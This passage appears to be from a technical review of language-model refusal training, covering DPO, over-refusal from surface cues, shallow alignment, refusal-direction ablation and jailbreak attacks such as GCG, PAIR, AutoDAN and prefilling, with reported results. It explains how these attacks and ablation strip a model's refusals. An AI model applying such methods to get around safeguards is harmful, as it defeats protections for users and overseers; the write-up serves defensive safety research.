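Filtering worked better than the supervised term, even though the preferred refusals still lost a great deal of probability. A change of −27.7 in log-probability makes one exact wording about a trillion times less likely. But the model can refuse in many other wordings, so displacement is dangerous only when the probability goes to compliant answers.

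The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal fell when Razin and colleagues kept more. Unlike in most of the experiments that varied the amount of data, adding refusal data here reduced refusal. But the quality of the data changed along with the amount, because each increase brought in pairs with more similar answers.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) also show in *Suan* that displacement need not reduce refusal. They gave base models from eight families some general supervised training, then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety preferences. DPO was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers to four sets of harmful prompts, even though the preferred answers became much less likely during training in Gemma-2, the model they tracked. It also increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality. So a developer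 can't tell whether a model is becoming more or less likely to refuse just from seeing the preferred answers lose probability.

### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

If similar pairs cause the problem, making the two answers more different could help, but *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they can also be too different. The study ran DPO on six models using the same 10,000 safety prompts but different sources of answers. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model being trained wrote the dispreferred ones. In another, the model being trained wrote all the answers and a reward model picked the best and worst.

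| Model | ASR, GPT-4o answers preferred | ASR, all answers self-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66% | 29% |

The training loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the preferred answers from the rest nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of what made it safe. Across all their datasets, the attack success rate was lowest when the answers were moderately easy to separate. They tested only 100 requests per model and did not search for attacks.

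The self-generated pairs did best here, but Razin and colleagues used nearly the same method and got the opposite result. The starting models probably explain the difference. Razin and colleagues used finished chat models that mostly refused, whereas Wang and colleagues used base models with a single round of supervised training. The base models probably produced more pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and choosing the best and worst of several answers would also have made the two answers in each pair differ more.

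### Separating refusal from unlearning

Even with one refusal and one harmful answer in every pair, DPO may teach refusal only weakly. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, analysed how strongly the loss pushes on each answer. Let G be how much the gap has grown since the start of training. Each update raises the refusal and lowers the harmful answer with a strength proportional to

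1 / (1 + e^(βG))

The strength is 0.5 at the start. If β is 0.5 and training makes the harmful answer about 22,000 times less likely without changing the probability of the refusal, G is 10 and the strength falls to 0.007. The model has then almost stopped learning from the pair, although it is no more likely to refuse than before. DPO also puts no direct limit on answers outside the pair, so an unfamiliar harmful answer could gain probability.

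Zhao, Cai and colleagues therefore split the loss in two, in a method they call Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR):

L_DOOR = −log π(r | x, start of h) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π(h | x) / π_ref(h | x) ) )

The left-hand term uses supervised training on a refusal r, placed after the opening words of a harmful answer h, to teach the model to stop and refuse even after it has begun to comply. The push towards r weakens only as r becomes likely. The right-hand term, which comes from an unlearning method called Negative Preference Optimization, lowers the probability of h and weakens once h is unlikely. A variant called W-DOOR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot".

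In the experiments, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B chat models were trained on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones, with a weight of 0.2 on the safety loss. The models were then tested against prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first few tokens of the model's answer, and two kinds of optimized attack. The supervised method in the table also trains on refusals that follow a harmful opening.

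| Training | Llama, prefilling | Llama, GCG | Llama, AutoDAN | Gemma, prefilling | Gemma, GCG | Gemma, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 34.6% | 19.0% | 9.8% |
| Supervised | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.0% |

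DOOR had a lower attack success rate than DPO under all three attacks on both models. The supervised method was nearly as good as DOOR under prefilling, so most of the improvement there seems to come from training on refusals after a harmful opening. Unlearning made more difference under GCG, where DOOR's attack success rate was 5 points lower than the supervised method's on both models.

In these tests, DPO lowered ASR for both models under all three attacks, even though it made a safe answer after a harmful opening less likely than in the original model. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues optimized the GCG and AutoDAN prompts against the original models and reused them on the trained ones. Adaptive attacks, optimized against each trained model, could give higher ASRs and a different ranking.

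### Does the reversal extend to optimized attacks?

A model that starts complying with plain harmful requests is clearly less safe, because an attacker can get those answers without any search. But it isn't necessarily less robust to optimized attacks. A long search might already have broken the original model on the same requests, and then the best attack would do no better after training than before. To find out, Razin and colleagues would have needed to run searches against their models before and after DPO.

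The closest evidence comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained three chat models on 10,000 safe and 10,000 unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and compared DPO with SafeDPO, a variant that requires a wider gap between two answers when only one is safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on three tests. Each test uses different requests, so the columns aren't comparable.

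| Model | Training | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 52.9% | 23.0% | 68% |
| | DPO | 29.7% | 34.8% | 28% |
| | SafeDPO | 27.8% | 53.3% | 22% |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 19.5% | 2.6% | 42% |
| | DPO | 16.0% | 6.5% | 24% |
| | SafeDPO | 13.5% | 9.1% | 32% |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 32.5% | 24.7% | 56% |
| | DPO | 21.2% | 9.5% | 44% |
| | SafeDPO | 19.5% | 20.8% | 48% |

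DPO made all three models safer on plain requests and under PAIR. It made Mistral and Qwen2 less safe under GCG, but made Vicuna safer. SafeDPO did better than DPO on plain requests and worse under GCG on every model. Its wider gap keeps the updates on safety pairs strong for longer, which is somewhat like giving those pairs a larger safety weight. So these results are what we would expect if weighting safety more heavily improved ordinary refusals but weakened resistance to suffixes.

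The GCG test is too weak to establish this. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built a transfer attack from 25 requests in 50 search steps, so the results may depend heavily on which suffix the search found, as they did in Meade and colleagues' repeated searches. SafeDPO's extra gap is also not the same as a larger w.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in ASR on Mistral and Qwen2 to overfitting to whichever answer in a pair the model finds easier to predict. Pairs of near-identical refusals can't explain the rise, because every unsafe prompt in this training set came with one safe and one unsafe answer. Their method, which puts less emphasis on the easier answer, lowered Mistral's ASR under GCG to 18.2%, below the original model's 23.0%. This result fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because they didn't measure whether the overfitting caused the weakness to GCG.

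## Do models learn what is harmful or what refused prompts look like?

Models seem to learn both. The harmful requests in a refusal dataset often share vocabulary, phrasing and format as well as harmful meaning. A shared feature is a surface cue if it is correlated with harmful prompts in the training data but does not make them harmful. Several experiments show that models learn these cues and then refuse harmless prompts that contain them. There is much less evidence on whether the cues also make models easier to break with optimized attacks.

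### How a cue can weaken a model that refuses more

Suppose a model decides whether to refuse by calculating

refusal score = a · h + b · s

Here h is how harmful a prompt's meaning is, s is how closely its wording resembles that of refused training prompts, and a and b are how heavily the model relies on h and s, respectively. A plain harmful prompt has h = 1 and s = 1. An attacker can rewrite it so that s becomes −1 while h stays at 1. A harmless prompt with suspicious wording has h = 0 and s = 1.

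Now suppose further refusal training moves (a, b) from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 2). The table gives the scores and the chance of refusal, assuming the logistic function converts scores into probabilities. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

| Prompt | Score before | Score after | Chance of refusal before | Chance of refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 1.5 | 3.2 | 82% | 96% |
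| Attacked harmful | 0.5 | −0.8 | 62% | 31% |
| Harmless lookalike | 0.5 | 2.0 | 62% | 88% |

The model now refuses more plain harmful prompts and fewer attacked ones, even though it relies on harmful meaning more than before. The plain score is a + b, and the attacked score is a − b. Both a and b grew, but b grew more, so the plain score rose and the attacked score fell.

The result also depends on how far the attacker can change the wording. If the attacker can only remove the cue, so that s = 0, the score rises from 1 to 1.2 and the extra training helps. With these numbers, the training hurts only if the attacker pushes s below about −0.13, where the wording counts as evidence that the prompt is harmless.

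The training loss can explain why b might grow. If the loss is −log p, where p is the chance of refusal, each training step raises a in proportion to h · (1 − p) and b in proportion to s · (1 − p). On plain harmful prompts, h and s are both 1, so a and b grow equally. In a real network, the feature that is easier to compute will probably gain more weight. Once p is close to 1, both updates nearly stop, so training does little to replace the cue with a better understanding of harm.

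*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Refusals are so similar that a simple cue can predict them well, leaving almost no error from which the model could learn about meaning. The paper's simplified analysis treats the cue as nearly constant, so it applies best to training sets that are almost entirely refusals. If the training set contains enough harmless prompts, some error will remain, because a constant cue can't separate them from harmful ones.

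The most useful harmless prompts would be those worded like the harmful ones. They have h = 0 and s = 1, so training the model to answer them lowers b without changing a. Training on varied attacks can also help, because training the model to refuse a harmful prompt with s = −1 raises a and lowers b.

### Finding the cues

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for cues by removing the harm from harmful training prompts. They had GPT-4o list the harmless parts of each prompt and rewrite it to be harmless with as few changes as possible. For example, a request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became a request for help retrieving them legally. They checked that GPT-4o would answer each new prompt, and tried again if it wouldn't. They call the resulting prompts refusal triggers.

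Xue and colleagues fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, which rarely refused anything, on the original harmful prompts. They then tested it on the harmless triggers and three sets of harmless paraphrases, each less similar to the triggers than the last. The table shows how often the model refused these prompts at two values of the safety weight w.

| Harmless prompts | Before training | w = 0.2 | w = 1 |
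|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

At w = 0.2, refusals became less common as the prompts grew less like the training data. Changing only the wording made almost no difference, so the cue here seems to be the harmless subject matter more than the exact words.

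In a second test, Xue and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat and compared its internal activations on ordinary user prompts with those on the triggers. The prompts it refused were closer to the triggers than the prompts it answered were. This fits their explanation but is only a correlation.

Liu and colleagues looked instead for individual words that influence refusals. They took harmful requests that a model refused, hid one token at a time, and measured how much the average log probability of the refusal changed. They kept the model's written reasoning fixed and averaged over three prompt formats so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them. The words this method finds aren't necessarily misleading, because the word that most affects a refusal may be the one that makes the request harmful.

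A paired test by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence. They took 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had GPT-4o write a harmless prompt around the influential words of each. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning for safety. It resisted 98.7% of the harmful prompts but did not fully answer 94.7% of the harmless ones. It still solved 91.8% of the problems in a mathematics test, so it wasn't refusing everything, but it couldn't tell these two groups of prompts apart.

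Format can be a cue too. Chat models receive each message inside a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends. On jailbreak versions of requests from StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 7B model after supervised safety training had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.0% with the template and 22.3% without it. Before safety training, removing the template changed the ASR by less than one percentage point. In Qwen3-4B, the ASR already depended heavily on the template before this training, so refusal training doesn't always cause the dependence.

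### Adding harmless prompts with the same cues

If cues cause over-refusal, training a model to answer harmless prompts that contain them should reduce over-refusal. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, with 248 prompts based on the cues, paired with helpful answers. They used supervised fine-tuning on three models and reinforcement learning on one of them. For Llama 2, the supervised examples put a short compliant opening before each refusal. In the table, over-refusal is measured on the hard prompts in OR-Bench, and attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench.

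| Training | Over-refusal, general data | Over-refusal, trigger data | ASR, general data | ASR, trigger data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, supervised | 99.9% | 59.2% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | 99.6% | 51.6% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Llama 2, supervised | 99.9% | 55.3% | 18.2% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3, reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 57.1% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

The trigger data cut over-refusal by more than 40 points in every case, although there was far less of it. But it also raised ASR, as adding harmless lookalikes often did in the studies of data mixtures. The low ASRs with general data are not very impressive, because these models refused almost anything that looked risky. The supervised Llama-3 model refused 95.8% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 1.0% when trained on the trigger data.

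The two sets of harmless data differ in both size and content, but another comparison suggests that content matters more. When Xue and colleagues used looser paraphrases of the triggers as the harmless data, the supervised Llama-3 model refused 55–60% of ordinary user prompts, up from 21%, while its ASR fell from 8.0% to about 4%.

All of these tests used plain requests, except those on Llama 2, where the attacker also supplied the start of the answer. The results therefore show how to reduce over-refusal, but not what happens under optimized attacks. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by keyword, which can inflate the attack success rate.

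Liu and colleagues did test optimized attacks. They added harmless prompts containing the influential words to the training data, with helpful answers written by another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. To make the model rely less on the template, they also blocked it from attending to the template's markers and trained it to give the same safe answer without them. The table shows results for the 7B model. Over-refusal is the average over three benchmarks, and each ASR is measured on 100 harmful requests.

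| Training | Over-refusal | ASR, GCG | ASR, PAIR | ASR, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 48.7% | 8% | 30% | 14% |
| Supervised, with DeShortcut-Align | 33.7% | 5% | 14% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with DeShortcut-Align | 31.0% | 5% | 0% | 2% |

The method reduced over-refusal and either lowered ASR or left it unchanged under each of the three attacks, as we would expect if reliance on cues had been helping the attacker. ASR fell from 16% to 5% under GCG and from 30% to 14% under PAIR, which are larger drops than chance would usually produce with 100 requests. But on three fixed sets of harmful prompts, average ASR rose slightly, from 0.1% to 2.9% with reinforcement learning and from 9.8% to 13.9% with supervised training, so a developer who used only those prompts would have concluded that the method made the model less safe.

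The harmless prompts account for most of the drop in over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues left them out of reinforcement learning but kept the template change, over-refusal was 70.0%. They did not test the two changes separately against optimized attacks, so we can't tell which one improved robustness. Optimizing a GCG suffix through a long chain of reasoning would take too much compute, so they optimized it to make the model skip its reasoning and begin with a compliant answer. Other searches might find stronger attacks.

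Of the two ordinary versions of the model, the one trained with reinforcement learning refused many more harmless prompts than the supervised one. Still, its ASR was twice as high under GCG, though far lower under PAIR. The difference under GCG could be due to chance, and the training methods and data also differed, but this is another case where a greater tendency to refuse didn't mean more robustness to every attack.

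In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that a developer can reduce over-refusal without weakening a model's defences. They made 16,000 prompts that look harmful but are not. One language model wrote each prompt and kept revising it to look more dangerous, while a second judged whether it was unsafe. They kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test group refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training answers explain which reading of the prompt is safe, help with that reading, and warn about unsafe readings.

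Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned several base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. For Llama-3-8B, adding the FalseReject examples cut direct refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts from 55.4% to 35.3%, and of FalseReject's own test prompts from 42.6% to 1.2%. On all four benchmarks of harmful requests, the share of safe answers stayed the same or rose slightly. They also report that the training did not increase vulnerability to GCG, AutoDAN or prefilling, and in some cases reduced it.

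The scoring may make the results on plain requests look somewhat better than they are. Zhang and colleagues count a partial answer that avoids harmful content as safe if the request is harmful and as useful if the request is harmless. A model that answered everything this way would score well on both kinds of request without being able to tell them apart. The training answers all follow this pattern, so the models may have learned a cautious style as well as a better sense of what is harmful.

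A model can learn to be safe from the content of the answers it is trained on, even when the added data contains no harmful requests. Llama-3-8B fine-tuned only on general reasoning examples gave safe answers to 17% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Adding 1,300 reasoning examples from FalseReject, all with harmless prompts, raised this to 100%.

### What attacks look like inside a model

If a model relies on cues, a successful attack should make a harmful prompt look harmless to it. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an artificial language, where the researchers could control exactly what made an input unsafe. Each input combined tasks with text to perform them on, like "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". Whether an input was unsafe depended on the combination, so the model couldn't rely on any one word. The researchers trained a small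 network of about three million parameters to carry out the tasks, then fine-tuned it to give a blank output for unsafe combinations.

At each layer, they calculated the average activations for safe inputs, μ_S, and for unsafe inputs, μ_U. For an input with activations v, they then measured

τ = ‖v − μ_U‖ − ‖v − μ_S‖

This measure is positive when an input is closer to the safe average and negative when it is closer to the unsafe one. Safety fine-tuning moved safe and unsafe inputs apart, and the same separation appeared in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3. But in the small network, inputs from successful attacks were close to the safe group, and stronger types of attack put them closer. The weight changes from fine-tuning strongly affected plain unsafe inputs but had little effect on these attack inputs.

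One of the strongest attacks used a symbol that stood for the same task as a familiar one but was missing from the safety data. This is like translating a harmful request into a language that the refusal examples don't cover. The meaning is unchanged, but the network no longer treats the input as one to refuse. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they optimized extra input embeddings to attack the network directly.

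The resemblance to safe inputs doesn't prove that misleading cues caused the failures. Jain and colleagues examined only successful attacks, and a network about to carry out a task probably has similar activations whether the task is safe or harmful. The attacks' success could therefore partly explain the similarity. Most of the attacks also followed fixed rules, so they weren't optimized against the network.

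### Learning only how a refusal begins

A model can also take a shortcut in its answers, by learning mainly how to begin a refusal. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. To measure it, they paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers. They gave a chat model and its base model the first k − 1 tokens of each answer, then compared their predictions for the next one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

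D_k = sum over all tokens v of p_chat(v) · log( p_chat(v) / p_base(v) )

D_k is zero if the chat model and the base model make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

Changing only the opening of its answers can make a model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these instructions. The rate fell to 16.4% when Qi and colleagues forced its answers to start with "I cannot", and to 2.1% when they used a longer apology. In ordinary text, something that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so the base model had already learned to continue it that way.

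Ordinary refusal data does little to correct this, since people don't normally write answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would come next. More training of the same kind could therefore keep strengthening the first few tokens without changing the rest, though Qi and colleagues didn't vary the amount of ordinary refusal data to test this.

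To fix this, Qi and colleagues train on what they call safety recovery examples, in which a refusal follows the opening of a harmful answer, as in DOOR. Half the time the opening is empty, which makes the example an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random length from 1 to 100 tokens, so the model learns to stop and refuse at many different points. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 of these examples, along with ordinary instructions paired with the model's own original answers. The last row of the table is for an attack that tries many settings for how the model samples its answers.

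| Attack | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model did about as well as before on standard tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its MMLU score barely changed. These tests don't include harmless prompts that look harmful, so they would miss most of any increase in over-refusal.

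Here, additional refusal training clearly made a model more robust to an optimized attack, but the new examples covered something the old training had missed. They helped less against GCG than against prefilling, which closely resembles the training examples. A search that aimed for a longer stretch of harmful text than GCG usually does might succeed more often. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that future adaptive attacks could get around their method.

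Zhang and colleagues used the same measurement to argue that training on FalseReject produces deeper alignment. Models trained on it differed from their base models over more of the answer than the official chat versions did. But Zhang and colleagues measured this on refusals of harmless prompts, whereas Qi and colleagues used harmful answers. The larger difference may only mean that the models trained on FalseReject were less likely to produce those refusals.

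### Does reliance on cues grow with more refusal training?

None of these studies varied the number of refusal examples while measuring how much the model relied on cues. The closest result is from Xue and colleagues, whose model refused 71% of the triggers at w = 0.2 and all of them at w = 1. But setting w to 1 removes the harmless examples from training, which could explain the increase. Xue and colleagues also didn't compare optimized attacks at the two weights.

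Liu and colleagues tracked a model's reliance on cues during reinforcement learning. For about the first 40 steps, over-refusal rose and the model's safety came to depend more on the template. From then until about step 100, over-refusal kept rising but dependence on the template fell. They interpret this as a shift from format cues to vocabulary cues. The model may instead have become so likely to refuse that removing the template no longer mattered. Either way, more training does not always increase reliance on every cue. Liu and colleagues did not run optimized attacks at different points in this training run.

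The result most like the worked example comes from the artificial-language study. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the small network with two learning rates, one ten times the other. The table shows how accurately the network carried out unsafe tasks, so lower numbers are safer. The mixed-task attack combines a safe task with an unsafe one, and the mixed-text attack uses text that contains both safe and unsafe material.

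| Training | Plain unsafe inputs | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unfamiliar task symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, lower rate | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| DPO, higher rate | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| Unlearning, lower rate | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Unlearning, higher rate | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

With both methods, stronger training made the network safer on plain unsafe inputs and mixed tasks, but slightly less safe under the two strongest attacks. Those attacks already worked more than 90% of the time, and their success rate rose by only 3 to 6 points. Jain and colleagues changed the weight on the dispreferred answer along with the learning rate, and neither change is the same as adding refusal data or raising the safety weight.

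In another of their experiments, however, increasing the weight change from supervised safety fine-tuning beyond its original size made the network more robust to jailbreaks without making it worse at safe tasks. So strengthening the same safety change can help, even when the original training data was narrow.

To test this directly, researchers could train copies of a model on increasing numbers of refusals and give each copy three kinds of prompts: harmful ones in the usual wording, the same requests in unusual wording, and harmless ones in the usual wording. In the worked example, these prompts score a + b, a − b and b respectively, so the results would show whether reliance on wording was growing faster than reliance on meaning. Researchers could then run a new attack search on each copy to see whether robustness fell as that happened.

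## Does a clearer refusal signal help the attacker?

A clearer refusal signal can help an attacker who can edit a model's internal activations. Against attackers who can only write prompts, however, strengthening the signal usually made models harder to break. The concern is that refusal training teaches a model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones so cleanly that an attacker has one obvious signal to remove.

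### The refusal direction

As a language model reads a prompt, it builds up a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, and every layer of the network adds to this list. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* compared these activations for harmful and harmless requests. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean of a(x) over harmful requests − mean of a(x) over harmless requests

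Here a(x) is the list of activations at one layer, near the end of prompt x. Removing the direction, or ablating it, means replacing each list of activations a with

a′ = a − (u · a) u

where u is r scaled to a length of 1. This erases whatever the model has stored along r and leaves everything else alone. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

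Ablation changes the model rather than the prompt, so it isn't an optimized attack in the sense used here. But the two may be related, since the same paper studied one adversarial suffix on one model and found that the suffix suppressed the refusal direction.

Ablation erases everything along the refusal direction, however large it is, while a suffix probably pushes the activations only a limited distance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever its total refusal signal is at least 4, and that further training makes the signal both stronger and more concentrated.

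| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Signal along the main direction | 5 | 12.8 |
| Signal along other directions | 5 | 3.2 |
| Signal left after ablating the main direction | 5 | 3.2 |
| Signal left after a suffix that takes away 7 | 3 | 9 |

Before the extra training, the model refuses under ablation and complies under the suffix. Afterwards it does the reverse. We therefore can't infer how a model responds to prompts from how it responds to ablation.

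Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions were clearly different, with the safety-related ones closer to each other than to the rest. Adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing, but ablation showed that several refusal components remained.

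### When training concentrates the signal

In latent adversarial training, developers perturb a model's internal activations during training and teach it to behave well anyway. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that this concentrated the refusal signal. They had expected it to spread the signal out, so that no single direction would capture it.

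They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one trained with perturbations to its input embeddings, and one trained with perturbations at its fourth layer (the latent version). For each version, they calculated the differences in activations at layer 14 of 32 between the harmful and harmless instructions in 100 pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split these differences into perpendicular components, ranked by how much of the variance each explained.

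| Model | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| Latent perturbations | 54% | 20% |

Two components explained about 74% of the variance in the latent version, compared with 54% in the original. Abbas and colleagues then ablated refusal directions in each model and measured how many of 520 requests it still refused. They tested each model with its own direction, the original model's, and the latent version's.

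| Model | Refusals, own direction ablated | Refusals, original model's direction ablated | Refusals, latent version's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent perturbations | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When each model's own direction was ablated, the latent version refused least. Across the three models, refusal was lower where the first component explained more variance, as we would expect if concentration makes ablation more effective. But three models is a very small sample, and the 3.5-point gap between the latent version and the original could easily be chance.

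When the same direction was used to attack every model, the latent version refused most, although its lead over the embedding version was within the margin of error. The latent version's direction was also the most damaging to all three models. It lowered the embedding version's refusal rate to 13.7%, compared with 38.1% when that model was attacked with its own direction. Much of the embedding version's apparent strength therefore came from its own direction poorly capturing what controlled its refusals.

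An attacker can also use a refusal direction taken from another model. Going by the lowest refusal rate in each row, the latent version still refuses most often, at 16.9% against 13.7% and 10.8% for the other two. Latent adversarial training seems to have made the refusal direction easier to measure accurately, which helps an attacker against all three models, but it did not make the latent version the weakest of them. These results cover only ablation. Abbas and colleagues tested no optimized prompts, and all their models came from Llama 2 7B Chat.

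### A theory of how long an attack has to be

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a theoretical reason why a more distinct signal might help an attacker who can only write prompts. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

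P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the two sources assign to a piece of text. A prompt works like evidence about which source the text comes from. Text more typical of the bad source increases the weight on that source, which makes the model's continuation more likely to come from it.

In a simplified version, each token of the prompt adds β to the log odds of the bad source. After n tokens, the log odds are

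ln(α / (1 − α)) + β · n

The two sources have equal weight when this is zero, which happens at

n = ln((1 − α) / α) / β

Refusal training should lower α, so the attacker needs a longer prompt. But if the training also makes bad behaviour more distinct from good behaviour, β rises and each prompt token has a larger effect.

| α | β | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 69 |
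| 0.001 | 0.15 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 35 |

Cutting α, the weight of the bad source, to a tenth raises the length from 46 tokens to 69 if β stays the same. A 50% rise in β cancels this gain, and doubling β leaves the model easier to attack than before either change. The length depends on the logarithm of α, so making an already rare behaviour rarer adds relatively little to it.

The actual theorem counts sentences, not tokens, and asks for more than equal weights. It guarantees that a prompt of length

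(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

can bring the model's average behaviour to within ε of a fixed bad level, on a scale from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the first and last rows of the table would need 83 and 53 sentences, so the conclusion is the same. Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one offers limited protection. With k answers, it adds only ln(k)/β to the length.

Wolf and colleagues estimated these quantities for Llama 2 models, using versions fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins for P₋. For Llama 2 13B Chat, their estimates implied that about three sentences would be enough, which was close to what they observed. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

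Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times higher after reinforcement learning from human feedback than in the pretrained model. This is the closest the study comes to showing that safety training makes attacks easier, and they leave the idea as a conjecture. They say that pretrained models take little effort to provoke, so a higher β doesn't mean that the trained model was easier to attack overall. The two behaviours they measured were agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are quite different from complying with harmful requests.

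### How far the theory reaches

The theorem gives a prompt length that is sufficient, but shorter prompts may also work. Even if refusal training reduces the guaranteed length from 83 sentences to 53, the shortest prompt that works could have become longer. An optimized attack looks for something close to this shortest prompt, so we can infer little about such an attack from a change in the guaranteed length.

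The theorem also requires the bad source to stay distinct from the good one however long the text gets. If the difference fades as the prompt grows, β isn't constant and the simple formula no longer holds. The bad source must also keep behaving badly after every prompt. Any model can be written as a mixture of two sources, but that doesn't guarantee one of them has this property.

An estimate of β from ordinary sentences also may not apply to a GCG suffix. The proof uses text drawn from the bad source, such as sentences expressing the unwanted behaviour, but a GCG suffix is usually odd text that neither source is likely to produce.

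The theory doesn't predict how α and β respond to more refusal training. To apply it to that question, researchers would have to estimate both parameters at several safety weights and check whether β rises faster than ln((1 − α)/α).

*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) provides some empirical support for the broader concern. Across 30 open models, those that judged harm better tended to be more susceptible to one class of attack.

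### Do requests with a stronger signal resist suffixes better?

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied which requests are easiest to attack with suffixes made for other requests. For each of four chat models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests and tested every suffix on the other 99, which gave 990,000 results per model.

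They measured each request's alignment with the refusal direction, r · a(x), before adding a suffix. They also measured how much the suffix reduced this alignment (the push) and how far it moved the activations perpendicular to the refusal direction. They then used a regression to estimate how each factor was related to the attack's success, with the other two held at their averages.

| Model | Change in log odds of success per standard deviation of alignment | Same, ignoring the other factors |
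|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | −1.54 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | −1.38 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

With the other factors held constant, requests with a stronger refusal signal were harder to attack in three of the four models. For Qwen and Llama 2, an increase of one standard deviation in alignment cut the odds of a successful attack by roughly three quarters. A larger push was associated with a higher attack success rate in all four models.

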